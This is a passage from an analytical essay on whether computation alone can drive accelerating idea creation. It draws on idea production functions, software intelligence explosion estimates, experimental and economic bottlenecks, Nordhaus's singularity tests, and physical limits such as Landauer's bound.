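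New problems may be hard to find. When Si, Yang and Hashimoto had their system generate 4,000 research ideas on each topic, only about 200 per topic were distinct. After the first few hundred ideas, most of the extra computation produced repeats. Better models may repeat themselves less, and a model that chooses good problems for itself would remove much of this limit. The growth equations also have to account for whether problems become harder as a field advances, which is a separate question.

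Changing the model has so far had a larger effect than running the same one for longer. Attempts with Astra costing more than $220,000 solved five of Bloom's 68 problems. By October 29, the total solved by anyone had reached 17, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) credits OpenAI's October release with many of them. OpenAI began training the model behind that release only on August 28, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

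Supporters of the equivalence claim could reasonably count this in their favor, since training a model also uses computation. But the three hours of thinking behind OpenAI's average result don't include the computation used to train the model. We also can't tell from that figure how much of the model's advantage came from a larger training run and how much from methods OpenAI's researchers devised.

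## Do new ideas get harder to find faster than computing grows?

A machine that creates ideas from computation will still slow down if each idea takes more computation than the last. Economists have measured how quickly ideas get harder for human researchers to find. They use an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from research effort and the existing stock of ideas. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, used this one:

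growth rate of A = c × S × A^(−b)

A is the level of a technology, S is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 0, a team of fixed size improves the technology by the same percentage every year. If b is 0.5, the team's yearly percentage gain halves each time the technology becomes four times better.

Their best-known case is Moore's law. They measured research effort by dividing the chip industry's research spending by a researcher's wage, which gives the number of people the money could have hired. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35% a year, doubling about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

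Over the same 43 years, chips improved about 3-million-fold. Since 3 million to the power of 0.2 is about 20, b for chips is only about 0.2, but even a value this small matters over a long period. If the industry had kept its staff at the 1971 level, the equation implies that chips would have improved only roughly a thousandfold by 2014.

For the whole US economy, A is productivity, the output from a given amount of labor and capital. Bloom and his colleagues estimated that the growth produced by a given number of researchers had fallen by about 5% a year since the 1930s. Productivity grew by less than 2% a year, and comparing the two rates gives a b of about 3.1. Each time productivity doubled, the same rate of growth therefore required more than eight times as many researchers.

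Evidence from other fields also mostly suggests that new ideas are getting harder to find. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, notes that research on corn yields grew at least sixfold without making the yields rise any faster. But cotton and wheat yields kept growing steadily for long periods with no increase in research. Clancy also considers whether researchers had moved on to goals that the figures don't measure. For this to explain the chip figures, the share of chip research devoted to packing in transistors would have to have fallen from 100% in 1970 to about 5%, which he finds hard to believe.

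The word "harder" is open to a reasonable objection. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls it odd to treat exponential growth as normal, and to be surprised that doubling a chip's density takes more people now that chips are millions of times denser than the original. Clancy gives the example of cooks who invent one recipe a year. Their stock of recipes grows by 10% a year when they have 10 and by 1% when they have 100, even though each recipe is no harder to invent than the last.

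The cooks have a b of exactly 1 in the idea production function. When b is between 0 and 1, a team of fixed size adds more ideas each year, but the percentage growth rate falls. The number of ideas it adds each year falls only when b is above 1.

### When computers replace the researchers

Now let A be computing performance, and suppose that machines take over all the research. If spending on the machines stays constant, the research effort it buys rises in step with computing performance, so S = A. The equation becomes

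growth rate of A = c × A^(1−b)

If b is below 1, better computers add research effort faster than ideas get harder to find, and growth speeds up. If b is above 1, growth slows. If b is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential.

The table starts from machines that can just match the human effort behind 35% growth a year:

| Value of b | First doubling of computing performance | Second | Third | Fourth |
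|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (chips) | 18 months | 10 months | 6 months | 3 or 4 months |
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 3.1 (the whole economy) | 4.5 years | 19 years | 82 years | about 350 years |

If b is 0.2, computing performance reaches infinity after about 3.6 years, a finite-time singularity like those in Moravec's equations. If b is 3.1, the machines quickly double performance once, and then progress almost stops.

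Kurzweil's basic equation, in which knowledge grows in proportion to computing performance, is the case b = 1. Each calculation then adds the same amount of knowledge, however much already exists. This is the only case in which the equivalence claim is exactly right over time. For any b, doubling the computation at a given moment doubles idea creation. But unless b is 1, the number of new ideas depends on how many the world already has as well as on how much computation it runs.

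The table assumes constant spending, full replacement of human researchers and no shortage of anything else that research needs. Rising spending could sustain growth when b is above 1, but growth would then depend on investors continuing to increase it. If b is 3.1 and spending rises by 10% a year, computing performance would eventually grow by a little under 5% a year.

The bottom row also applies a figure for the whole economy to computers, whose own b was much lower. A more realistic calculation lets computers improve at their own pace and estimates their effect on research elsewhere. Growth in the economy stays steady if research effort grows 3.1 times as fast as productivity. If machines did all the research and computing performance kept growing by 35% a year, productivity could then grow by about 11% a year. That is several times the historical rate, even though ideas would keep getting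 harder to find.

On these figures, computing has grown faster than ideas have become harder to find. The number of researchers needed for a given rate of progress rose by about 7% a year for chips and 5% a year for the economy, while computing improved by 35% a year.

These figures count research effort in people, but the researchers' computers were improving too. Suppose we credit computers with a fifth of the research on chips. A fifth of 35% is 7%, so research effort would have grown by about 14% a year instead of 7%, and b would be 0.4 instead of 0.2. b stays below 1 as long as computers' share of the credit for the period from 1971 to 2014 is less than about four-fifths, which seems a safe assumption. But the larger their share of the credit for past progress, the less reason there is to expect a speed-up when they take over the rest of the research. This is a problem for anyone who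 argues that computers were already doing most of it.

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers's argument for a singularity depends on a similar assumption, that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent machines. He calls this the proportionality thesis. Suppose a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer. If the thesis is true, it can design a machine at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and after 25 steps the latest machine is more than ten times as intelligent as the first designer. If each step takes the same time, the thesis means that b never rises above 1.

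Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He regards the difference in their ability to design things as relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is evidence about a single moment, while the thesis has to hold all the way from human intelligence to something vastly greater. The moment was also unusually favorable, because nobody had yet made the easy discoveries in computing. Thorstad also distinguishes intelligence from design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

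Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easiest fish are caught first, and the ones that remain are deeper and warier. A better angler still has only those fish to catch, so he expects artificial researchers to face the same problem as human ones. In drug research, for example, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

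Thorstad makes a similar complaint about the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested that engineers could quickly improve the first computer emulation of a human brain by simplifying it. Thorstad accepts that the first improvements might come quickly, but sees no reason to think they would continue long enough to produce superintelligence.

Thorstad cites the 18-fold rise in chip researchers as a prime example of ideas getting harder to find, and warns that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds. The best reply is that computing performance compounds too, and the rise in researchers was spread over 43 years and more than 20 doublings in performance. If machines had been doing the research, their capacity would have grown about 3-million-fold while the work became 18 times harder. Growth slows down only if b is above 1, and Thorstad's examples mostly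 show only that it is above 0.

He has a better argument against the assumption that research ability rises in proportion to computing performance. He cites a study by Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling. In all five, exponential growth in computation brought only linear gains in performance.

Suppose research effort in the equation grows with the logarithm of computing performance, as Vinge suggested software might, so that S = 1 + ln A, and b stays at 0.2. The growth rate more than doubles by the time computing performance has risen 55-fold. It then falls, returning to its starting level once performance has risen about 600,000-fold. Someone who took measurements during the rise in the growth rate would correctly find that progress was accelerating, but would be badly wrong to expect the acceleration to continue.

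It is hard to say whether research ability grows this slowly, because the answer depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess, for example, a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent can expect to score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and another 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten again. The ratio therefore grows exponentially when the rating grows linearly.

Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure of performance that does grow exponentially. One candidate is the time horizon used by METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction reduced the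 values for recent models by up to a fifth, which still leaves a very large increase. But nobody knows whether a model that completes tasks 60 times as long contributes 60 times as much to research.

### Research on AI software

Growth could speed up sooner in AI software than in chips, because better software doesn't need a new factory. If programmers halve the computation an artificial researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers.

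Researchers measure the strength of this feedback with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. In the idea production function, r is 1/b, so growth on a fixed supply of chips speeds up if r is above 1. A b of 0.2 gives an r of 5, and a b of 3.1 gives an r of about 0.3.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) used evidence on how quickly research has improved AI algorithms. They concluded that once AI systems automate AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, even without more chips. They also thought there might be ways around two practical obstacles, the months it takes to train a new system and the computation that experiments use.

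Estimates of r are very uncertain. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the estimates fall on both sides of it. They also warn that the data are poor on both research effort and the resulting progress.

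Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, modeled in more detail how such a speed-up might unfold. They say that their work and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on the same estimates, published by Besiroglu and colleagues in 2024. The two studies therefore don't necessarily provide more evidence than one would, and if the estimates are too high, both will be too optimistic about the feedback.

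An earlier thesis by Besiroglu (2020), which Clancy describes, shows why r is so hard to estimate. It measured research effort by counting the researchers who published in each area of machine learning. In computer vision, that number rose about tenfold, yet progress on standard tests did not speed up. This means that ideas got harder to find, but it doesn't show that b was above 1. With a tenfold rise in effort, b would be about 0.3 if the technology became 1,000 times better and about 2 if it became only three times better. Deciding between such figures requires a scale for "better", which accuracy at classifying pictures does not provide.

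### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

An estimate of r describes what would happen if machines did all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead examines how strong the feedback is while people still do much of it. They look for what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without growth in staff, training computation or other outside inputs.

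They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A self-sustaining acceleration requires that

return to research × research effort gained per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

They use a value of 1 for the return to research. The efficiency of AI algorithms, the number of staff and the quantity of chips had all been roughly tripling every year, so 1% more research effort went with 1% more efficiency. They use 6.5 for the effect of better algorithms, based on the relationship between models' index scores and the computation used to train them. At that value, a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. The remaining number therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, which means each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15% or more.

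Their best evidence suggests that productivity rises about 9% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points gives the 9% figure, compounded, but reaching the threshold would have taken nearly a twelvefold gain.

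Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point.

Feedback below the threshold can still have a large effect. At 9%, a one-point improvement from an outside cause, such as a bigger training run, eventually leads to research that adds a little over half a point. That half point leads to about another third of a point, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. But progress would slow down if the outside improvements stopped.

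Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation is fragile. They list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because some cover only the main stage of training and others cover everything. If we use tenfold instead of threefold and change nothing else, the threshold drops from 15% to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. If we use 2.5-fold, the threshold rises to 18%.

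The gain per point is also unlikely to be constant. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If the first eight of Claude's 16 points had not raised productivity, each of the last eight would have had to raise it by about 17%, which is above the threshold, to produce a fourfold gain. For a twofold gain, each would have had to raise it by about 9%.

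The growth of research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. This suggests that its researchers were finding the models far more useful, and that research effort may be growing much faster than the calculation assumes. If it is, and algorithms are not also improving faster, the return to research has fallen below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

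The acceleration might not last even after crossing the threshold. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Overall efficiency can then never more than double, however much that process improves. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, though they point out that even a temporary self-sustaining acceleration would be notable. Thorstad would see a growth spurt as a case where evidence from one moment misleads.

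An acceleration could also stop because there was too little computing power to benefit from better algorithms. The calculation treats better algorithms as a substitute for more training computation, but the transformer's advantage over older designs grew with the scale of training. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which new algorithms improve a model only up to a limit set by the computation available to train it. Artificial researchers could keep inventing better algorithms after that, but the models would not improve until someone built more computers.

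The acceleration might also be confined to a few fields. Computers can check the results of improving an algorithm, and of much programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration in abilities at such checkable tasks is more likely in the near term than one in all abilities. AI systems could then get better at AI research at an increasing rate while their contribution to medicine or geology grew no faster than before.

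## What besides computation limits progress?

Suppose a machine could do all the thinking in research, far faster than people. In The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued that "not much" would happen the day after it appeared. He used "thinkism" to mean the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued that no mind could work out how cells age by reading every published paper, because the papers don't contain enough data. That would require more experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Likewise, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

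Kelly thought that an AI more intelligent than people might well appear before 2045, and he hoped it would greatly speed up discovery. He denied just one part of the equivalence claim, that computation is the only limit on idea creation.

His examples involve two different limits. A shortage of colliders restricts how many experiments physicists can run each year, and money can relieve it. A cell's slow metabolism delays each result but doesn't by itself reduce the number of discoveries. If an experiment on mice takes two years, laboratories that start twice as many get twice as many results two years later. The delay matters most when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. Five such experiments take ten years, however many laboratories there are. In Kurzweil's equations, new knowledge speeds up research immediately, so they leave out the delay as well as the shortage.

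### Can experiments go faster?

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, argues that a superhuman AI could choose better experiments, run them faster, run more of them at once and use less material. Laboratories already do some of this. One robotic system tests 1,536 compounds in a single cycle, using 23 billionths of a liter of each. As a hypothetical example of saving material, *Think Twice* describes replacing the weights that Galileo supposedly dropped from the Leaning Tower of Pisa with a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber. Thousands of these drops would take no longer than one drop from the tower.

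The reply also cites the Second World War, when engineers developed radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within about six years. Its guess is that innovation ran three or four times faster than before the war. If so, more money and researchers can speed up experimental work considerably, though the wartime speedup was far less than a thousandfold.

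Running experiments in parallel helps most at the start of a search. A robot that tests 1,536 compounds at once finds a promising drug sooner, but patients may still have to take the drug for months before doctors know whether it works.

The most important reply is that thinking can replace some experiments by helping researchers choose better ones. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn as much from ten experiments as a lesser one would from a thousand. Its evidence is how long people have taken to use what they already had. The oldest known lens is about 2,700 years old, yet nobody saw a cell through a microscope until the seventeenth century. Poor glass may explain some of that delay, but probably not all.

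Simulation can replace experiments where scientists already know the rules. Kelly accepted that computers would one day simulate cells, but he pointed out that somebody would have to check the simulations against real cells, and that these checks could go no faster than the cells themselves. *Think Twice* argues in response that a model needs checking only once, and can then run millions of times faster than the real thing.

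Protein folding supports both sides. Kelly quoted, as an example of thinkism, a story in which an AI solves the problem in a few hours. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can now predict the shapes of many proteins within minutes or hours, where a laboratory might have needed months or years. But its predictions depend on earlier experiments, because DeepMind trained it on more than 100,000 shapes that laboratories had determined over about half a century.

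### When thinking takes 80% of the time

Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks, 80 for thinking and 20 for experiments. If the thinking goes a thousand times faster, the experiments still take 20 weeks, so the project finishes only about five times as fast, and even instant thinking wouldn't raise that above five.

The table shows how many times faster the project goes if the experiments get shorter too:

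| Speed of thinking | Experiments take 20 weeks | Experiments take 10 weeks | Experiments take 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as fast | 3.6 | 5.6 | 10 |
| 1,000 times as fast | 5 | 9.9 | 48 |
| Instant | 5 | 10 | 50 |

Most of the benefit in the first column comes from the first tenfold increase in thinking speed. The next hundredfold increase adds less than halving the experiments would. If artificial scientists have computation to spare, they should therefore use it to find ways to run fewer or shorter experiments, even if this takes an enormous amount of thought.

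In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He was imagining millions of copies of a model that was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and worked 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He still expected only a tenfold speedup, because experiments on cells and animals would take time, as would clinical trials. At that rate, a century of progress would take a decade, almost 90,000 times as long as the hour in Kurzweil's illustration.

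Even if thinking were instant, a project could run ten times faster only if its experiments took no more than a tenth of the time the whole project used to take. Clinical trials alone usually take up much more than a tenth of a drug's development time. Amodei answered that trials are slow partly because most drugs work only slightly, and that a drug with a large, obvious effect needs less testing.

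AI has so far shortened drug design more than drug trials. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target and design a drug, rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs. It had a candidate by early 2021, after about 18 months. In a later trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The results appeared in 2025, and a new drug normally needs larger trials after that. Designing the molecule instantly would have brought those results forward by at most about 18 months.

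This doesn't refute Amodei, whose ten-year estimate starts only once the AI he described exists. But there isn't good evidence for his estimate yet. Claude's part in finding a new enzyme system in 2026 is the kind of contribution he had in mind, but a single discovery whose credit is disputed can't show that discoveries are arriving ten times as fast.

### The scarcest input

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. For example, σ is 2 if a 1% rise in the cost of experiments relative to thinking leads laboratories to use 2% more thinking per experiment. When σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. When σ is below 1, the supply of experiments limits research output, however much thinking there is.

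Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied this reasoning to AI, starting from William Baumol's observation that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often become a smaller part of the economy. Food gets cheap, and people spend more of their income on services that nobody has learned to provide much faster. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They found that the same problem could prevent explosive growth when AI automates the production of ideas, as The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* notes. Automating most of the steps in research could therefore have a very different effect from automating all of them.

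Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the hard-to-improve tasks weak links. They work out what happens if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stays the same. If those tasks account for a share s of all costs, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

If σ is 1/2, the exponent is 1, and an s of 0.8 gives a factor of 5. The 100-week project gives the same factor, because adding up the time each step takes is equivalent to assuming that σ is 1/2. With the same s, infinitely fast thinking only doubles output if σ is 0.3. If σ is 0.75, it multiplies output by 125, and as σ approaches 1, the gain grows without limit.

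Kelly and *Think Twice* in effect disagree about σ. If a cleverer scientist needs just as many experiments per discovery, σ is low and extra thinking soon adds almost nothing. σ is higher if ten well-chosen experiments can replace a thousand, in which case more computation speeds up a much larger part of research.

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3 for the economy as a whole. Tasks that software performs make up around 2% of US output, so making them infinitely productive would add less than 2% to output. They also calculate that if machines took over half of all paid work, worth a third of output, and did it with infinite productivity, output would rise by less than a fifth. It would rise by half if σ were 1/2 and more than triple if σ were 3/4.

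Past increases in computing power are consistent with the idea that other factors limit progress. Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that people today have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as people had in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive.

Jones and Tonetti find that growth has come mainly from using machines for more tasks. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but had kept improving the machines for tasks already automated, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The estimate relies on ChatGPT's judgments of when businesses automated each task, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". In their main results, machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. Halving the rate of automation estimated by ChatGPT cuts that figure to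 0.1 percentage points.

Every task in this model is essential, but a bottleneck need not be permanent, because people can be replaced at a task once somebody builds a machine that does it well enough. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth speeds up. If machines everywhere keep improving at the pace of past decades, growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. If they improve as fast as machines in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060. But if people must always do even a few essential tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

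In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 10% to 13% in different versions of Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. The prediction is higher largely because Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen sooner. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, also conclude that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all production work, including making more machines. These conclusions are consistent with the mathematics of weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to how serious they think the bottlenecks are.

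The equivalence claim applies to a world where machines can do every intellectual task, so none of them is a weak link. The remaining weak links would be physical. Robots could run the laboratories and build new ones, which would relieve a shortage of equipment, but they would still have to wait for mice to grow old in experiments that depend on it.

### More ideas than anyone can develop

Artificial scientists might also think of more ideas than anyone could try out. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman modeled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as a plant breeder crosses existing varieties. Increasing the number of varieties from 100 to 1,000 raises the number of possible pairs from 4,950 to 499,500, about a hundredfold.

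The breeder still has to plant each cross to test it. If the fields have room for 500 crosses a year, testing every pair from 100 varieties takes about ten years, and testing every pair from 1,000 varieties takes about 1,000 years. In Weitzman's model, a shortage of possible ideas limits growth at first, and later the limit is the capacity to develop them. Growth then settles at a steady rate that depends on the share of income a society invests in developing ideas.

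This limit differs from ideas becoming harder to find, since the breeder has far more ideas than land to test them on. A machine that could pick out the best 500 crosses already on the list would be extremely valuable, but one that suggested another million would not help.

Weitzman's limit counts against the equivalence claim only if developing ideas requires more than computation. Mathematicians couldn't quickly read the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, but checking a proof is intellectual work, so machines could take it over and computation would remain the only limit. Developing a new variety of wheat also requires a field and a growing season, so computation is not the only limit there.

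### When the experiments run on computers

AI research is a special case because its experiments also consist of computation. Researchers test a new training method by training a model with it. Buying more computers therefore provides both more artificial researchers and more capacity to run their experiments. If computation is enough for progress in any field outside mathematics, it should be enough in AI research.

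If software improves while the supply of chips stays fixed, the extra artificial researchers may have to wait for computation to test their ideas. Better software would then do less to speed up further improvements, although buying more chips would relieve the shortage.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ, which describes how easily researchers' labor can replace computation for experiments. If σ is above 1, more artificial researchers can make up for a lack of chips by designing better experiments. Software could then improve explosively, provided ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, an explosion on a fixed supply of chips requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without help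 from AI.

Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. They estimated a σ of 2.58 from how much more computation the companies used per employee as its relative price fell. This estimate would mean that labor and computation can easily replace each other.

They then counted how many training runs of the largest size a company's research computers could perform, instead of counting calculations. The largest AI models grew enormously over the decade, and testing whether an idea will work on them may require an experiment of nearly the same size. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without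 extra experiments.

The estimates differ because calculations became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of a calculation falls to a tenth while the largest models need 1,000 times as many calculations, a full-sized experiment costs 100 times as much. In the first estimate, a company that spends a growing share of its budget on computing appears to be replacing people with something that got cheaper. In the second, it appears to be paying more for something that got more expensive because it can't do without it.

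Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and the companies don't publish how much computation they use for research. A news report put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research computation at a third of its spending on training. Whitfill and Wu assumed the same ratio for every company in every year, which makes the number of full-sized experiments constant. They acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

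The second version would also count against the equivalence claim. If a company doubles its research computation, it can run twice as many full-sized experiments. But if it also doubles the size of its largest model, each experiment takes twice as much computation, so the number of experiments stays the same. If a company always trained the largest model it could, growth in its computing would not increase the number of full-sized experiments it could run, however fast that growth was.

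Researchers could run fewer large experiments if they could predict from small ones how a method will work at full size. Artificial researchers might become better at this than people. But the transformer's advantage over older designs hardly showed in small experiments, so researchers who rely on them may miss some of the most valuable ideas.

Later models haven't settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu's work but does not model shortages of computation for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues list several separate possible bottlenecks, including human labor and the computation needed to run AI researchers, conduct experiments and train new models. They also list data, which more computation may not be able to replace.

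### Looking for a singularity in the economy

If information technology were overcoming all these limits, economic statistics should eventually show it. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) defined an economic singularity as the point at which growth passes 20% a year. He thought the crucial question was whether information can replace labor, energy and materials, since "the economy does not run on bits alone".

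In his simulation, σ is 1.25, the number of workers stays constant and information technology improves by 10% a year. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. If σ is below 1, improvements in information technology eventually stop mattering.

Nordhaus proposed six tests of whether the US economy was heading that way. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of them, adds other indicators and updates the results monthly. The table compares his results with those for July 2026:

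| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labor (σ above 1) | Ambiguous | Not included, because it is hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Neutral |
| A growing share of income goes to owners of capital | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing faster and faster relative to output | Negative | Not included, because the ratio might fall instead |
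| Information technology is a growing share of capital | Positive | One strong and two mild indicators |
| Statistics are missing productivity gains | Negative | Not included, because regular data are lacking |

Even the two positive results imply that the singularity is far away. Capital's share of income was rising by about half a percentage point a year. At that rate, it would take until around 2100 to reach 80%, the level at which growth passed 20% a year in the simulation. Information technology's share of capital would take more than a century to get that high. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, both then and in the version he published in 2021.

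In July 2026, two of a Stanford lab's 12 indicators gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The neutral ones included growth in output and productivity, which matter most. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

Its "strong evidence" is also weaker than it sounds. The lab compares each indicator with what it would expect if the trend had stopped in 2010, so an indicator can score well just by continuing to rise as it always has, and the two indicators that gave strong evidence have done this. The share of information-processing equipment in business equipment, which gave mild evidence, had only returned to its early-2000s level.

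These tests would detect a singularity that had begun to affect the economy, but they can't rule out one that depends on a later breakthrough. In Moravec's equations, the pace of progress has hardly changed 13 years before it becomes infinite. Similarly, in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth explodes if machines can eventually do every task and dies away if they can do only most of them, but the two paths look the same for the first 75 years.

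## How far can computation itself grow?

Even if computation were the only limit on ideas, progress would slow when growth in computing power slowed. Physics limits computing in several ways, and engineers will probably reach the limit on heat first.

### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must give off heat of at least

kT ln 2

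T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.8 × 10^−21 joules. This minimum exists because the basic laws of physics are reversible, so no process destroys information. When a computer resets a memory cell to 0, the record of what the cell held passes into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Ordinary logic constantly erases bits. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs.

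Present chips give off far more heat than Landauer's minimum. *Controlled Erasure as a Building Block for Universal Thermodynamically-Robust Superconducting Computing* (2024) puts their heat at about 10,000 times that minimum, while *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) puts the average computer system millions of times above it. The gap is closing. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the calculations per watt of Nvidia's best chips had grown by 55% a year. At that pace, chips would close a 10,000-fold gap in 21 years and a million-fold gap in 31.

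That is roughly when Kurzweil expects the singularity, but his figures exceed the limit. He estimates that the machines people buy in a single year in the mid-2040s will perform 10^35 calculations per second. Real calculations erase many bits, but even if each erased only one, those machines would give off 280 trillion watts of heat, about 14 times the rate at which humanity now uses energy.

Reversible computing, which Kurzweil discusses in his 2005 book, avoids the minimum energy needed to erase information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation without erasing anything, as long as it can undo every step. One suitable component is the Toffoli gate, which leaves two bits unchanged and flips a third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, the gate stores the AND of the first two there without erasing them. Once the computer has copied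 out its final answer, it can run backward to clear its intermediate results.

Even a reversible computer makes errors, and removing each one uses at least the energy set by Landauer's limit. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) points out that this energy use grows in proportion to the length of the calculation, however low the error rate. But with one error in a billion steps, Kurzweil's 280 trillion watts would fall to 280,000, so errors needn't be a serious obstacle. Reversible machines may have to run slowly, though, and that might be a serious obstacle. Engineers have built small reversible circuits, but the chips that AI companies buy are not reversible.

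### One kilogram of matter

Energy also limits speed. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd started from a result in quantum mechanics, that a system with energy E needs a certain minimum time to change into a clearly different state. A computer can therefore perform at most

2E/(πħ)

operations per second, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. One kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules by E = mc², so it can perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't help, because each one runs proportionally slower.

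This machine would be impractical because all its matter would have to become energy, and its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Even with fewer than one error in 10 billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. Lloyd estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10^40 operations per second. Kurzweil's figure for a "cold" computer of the same mass is 10^42.

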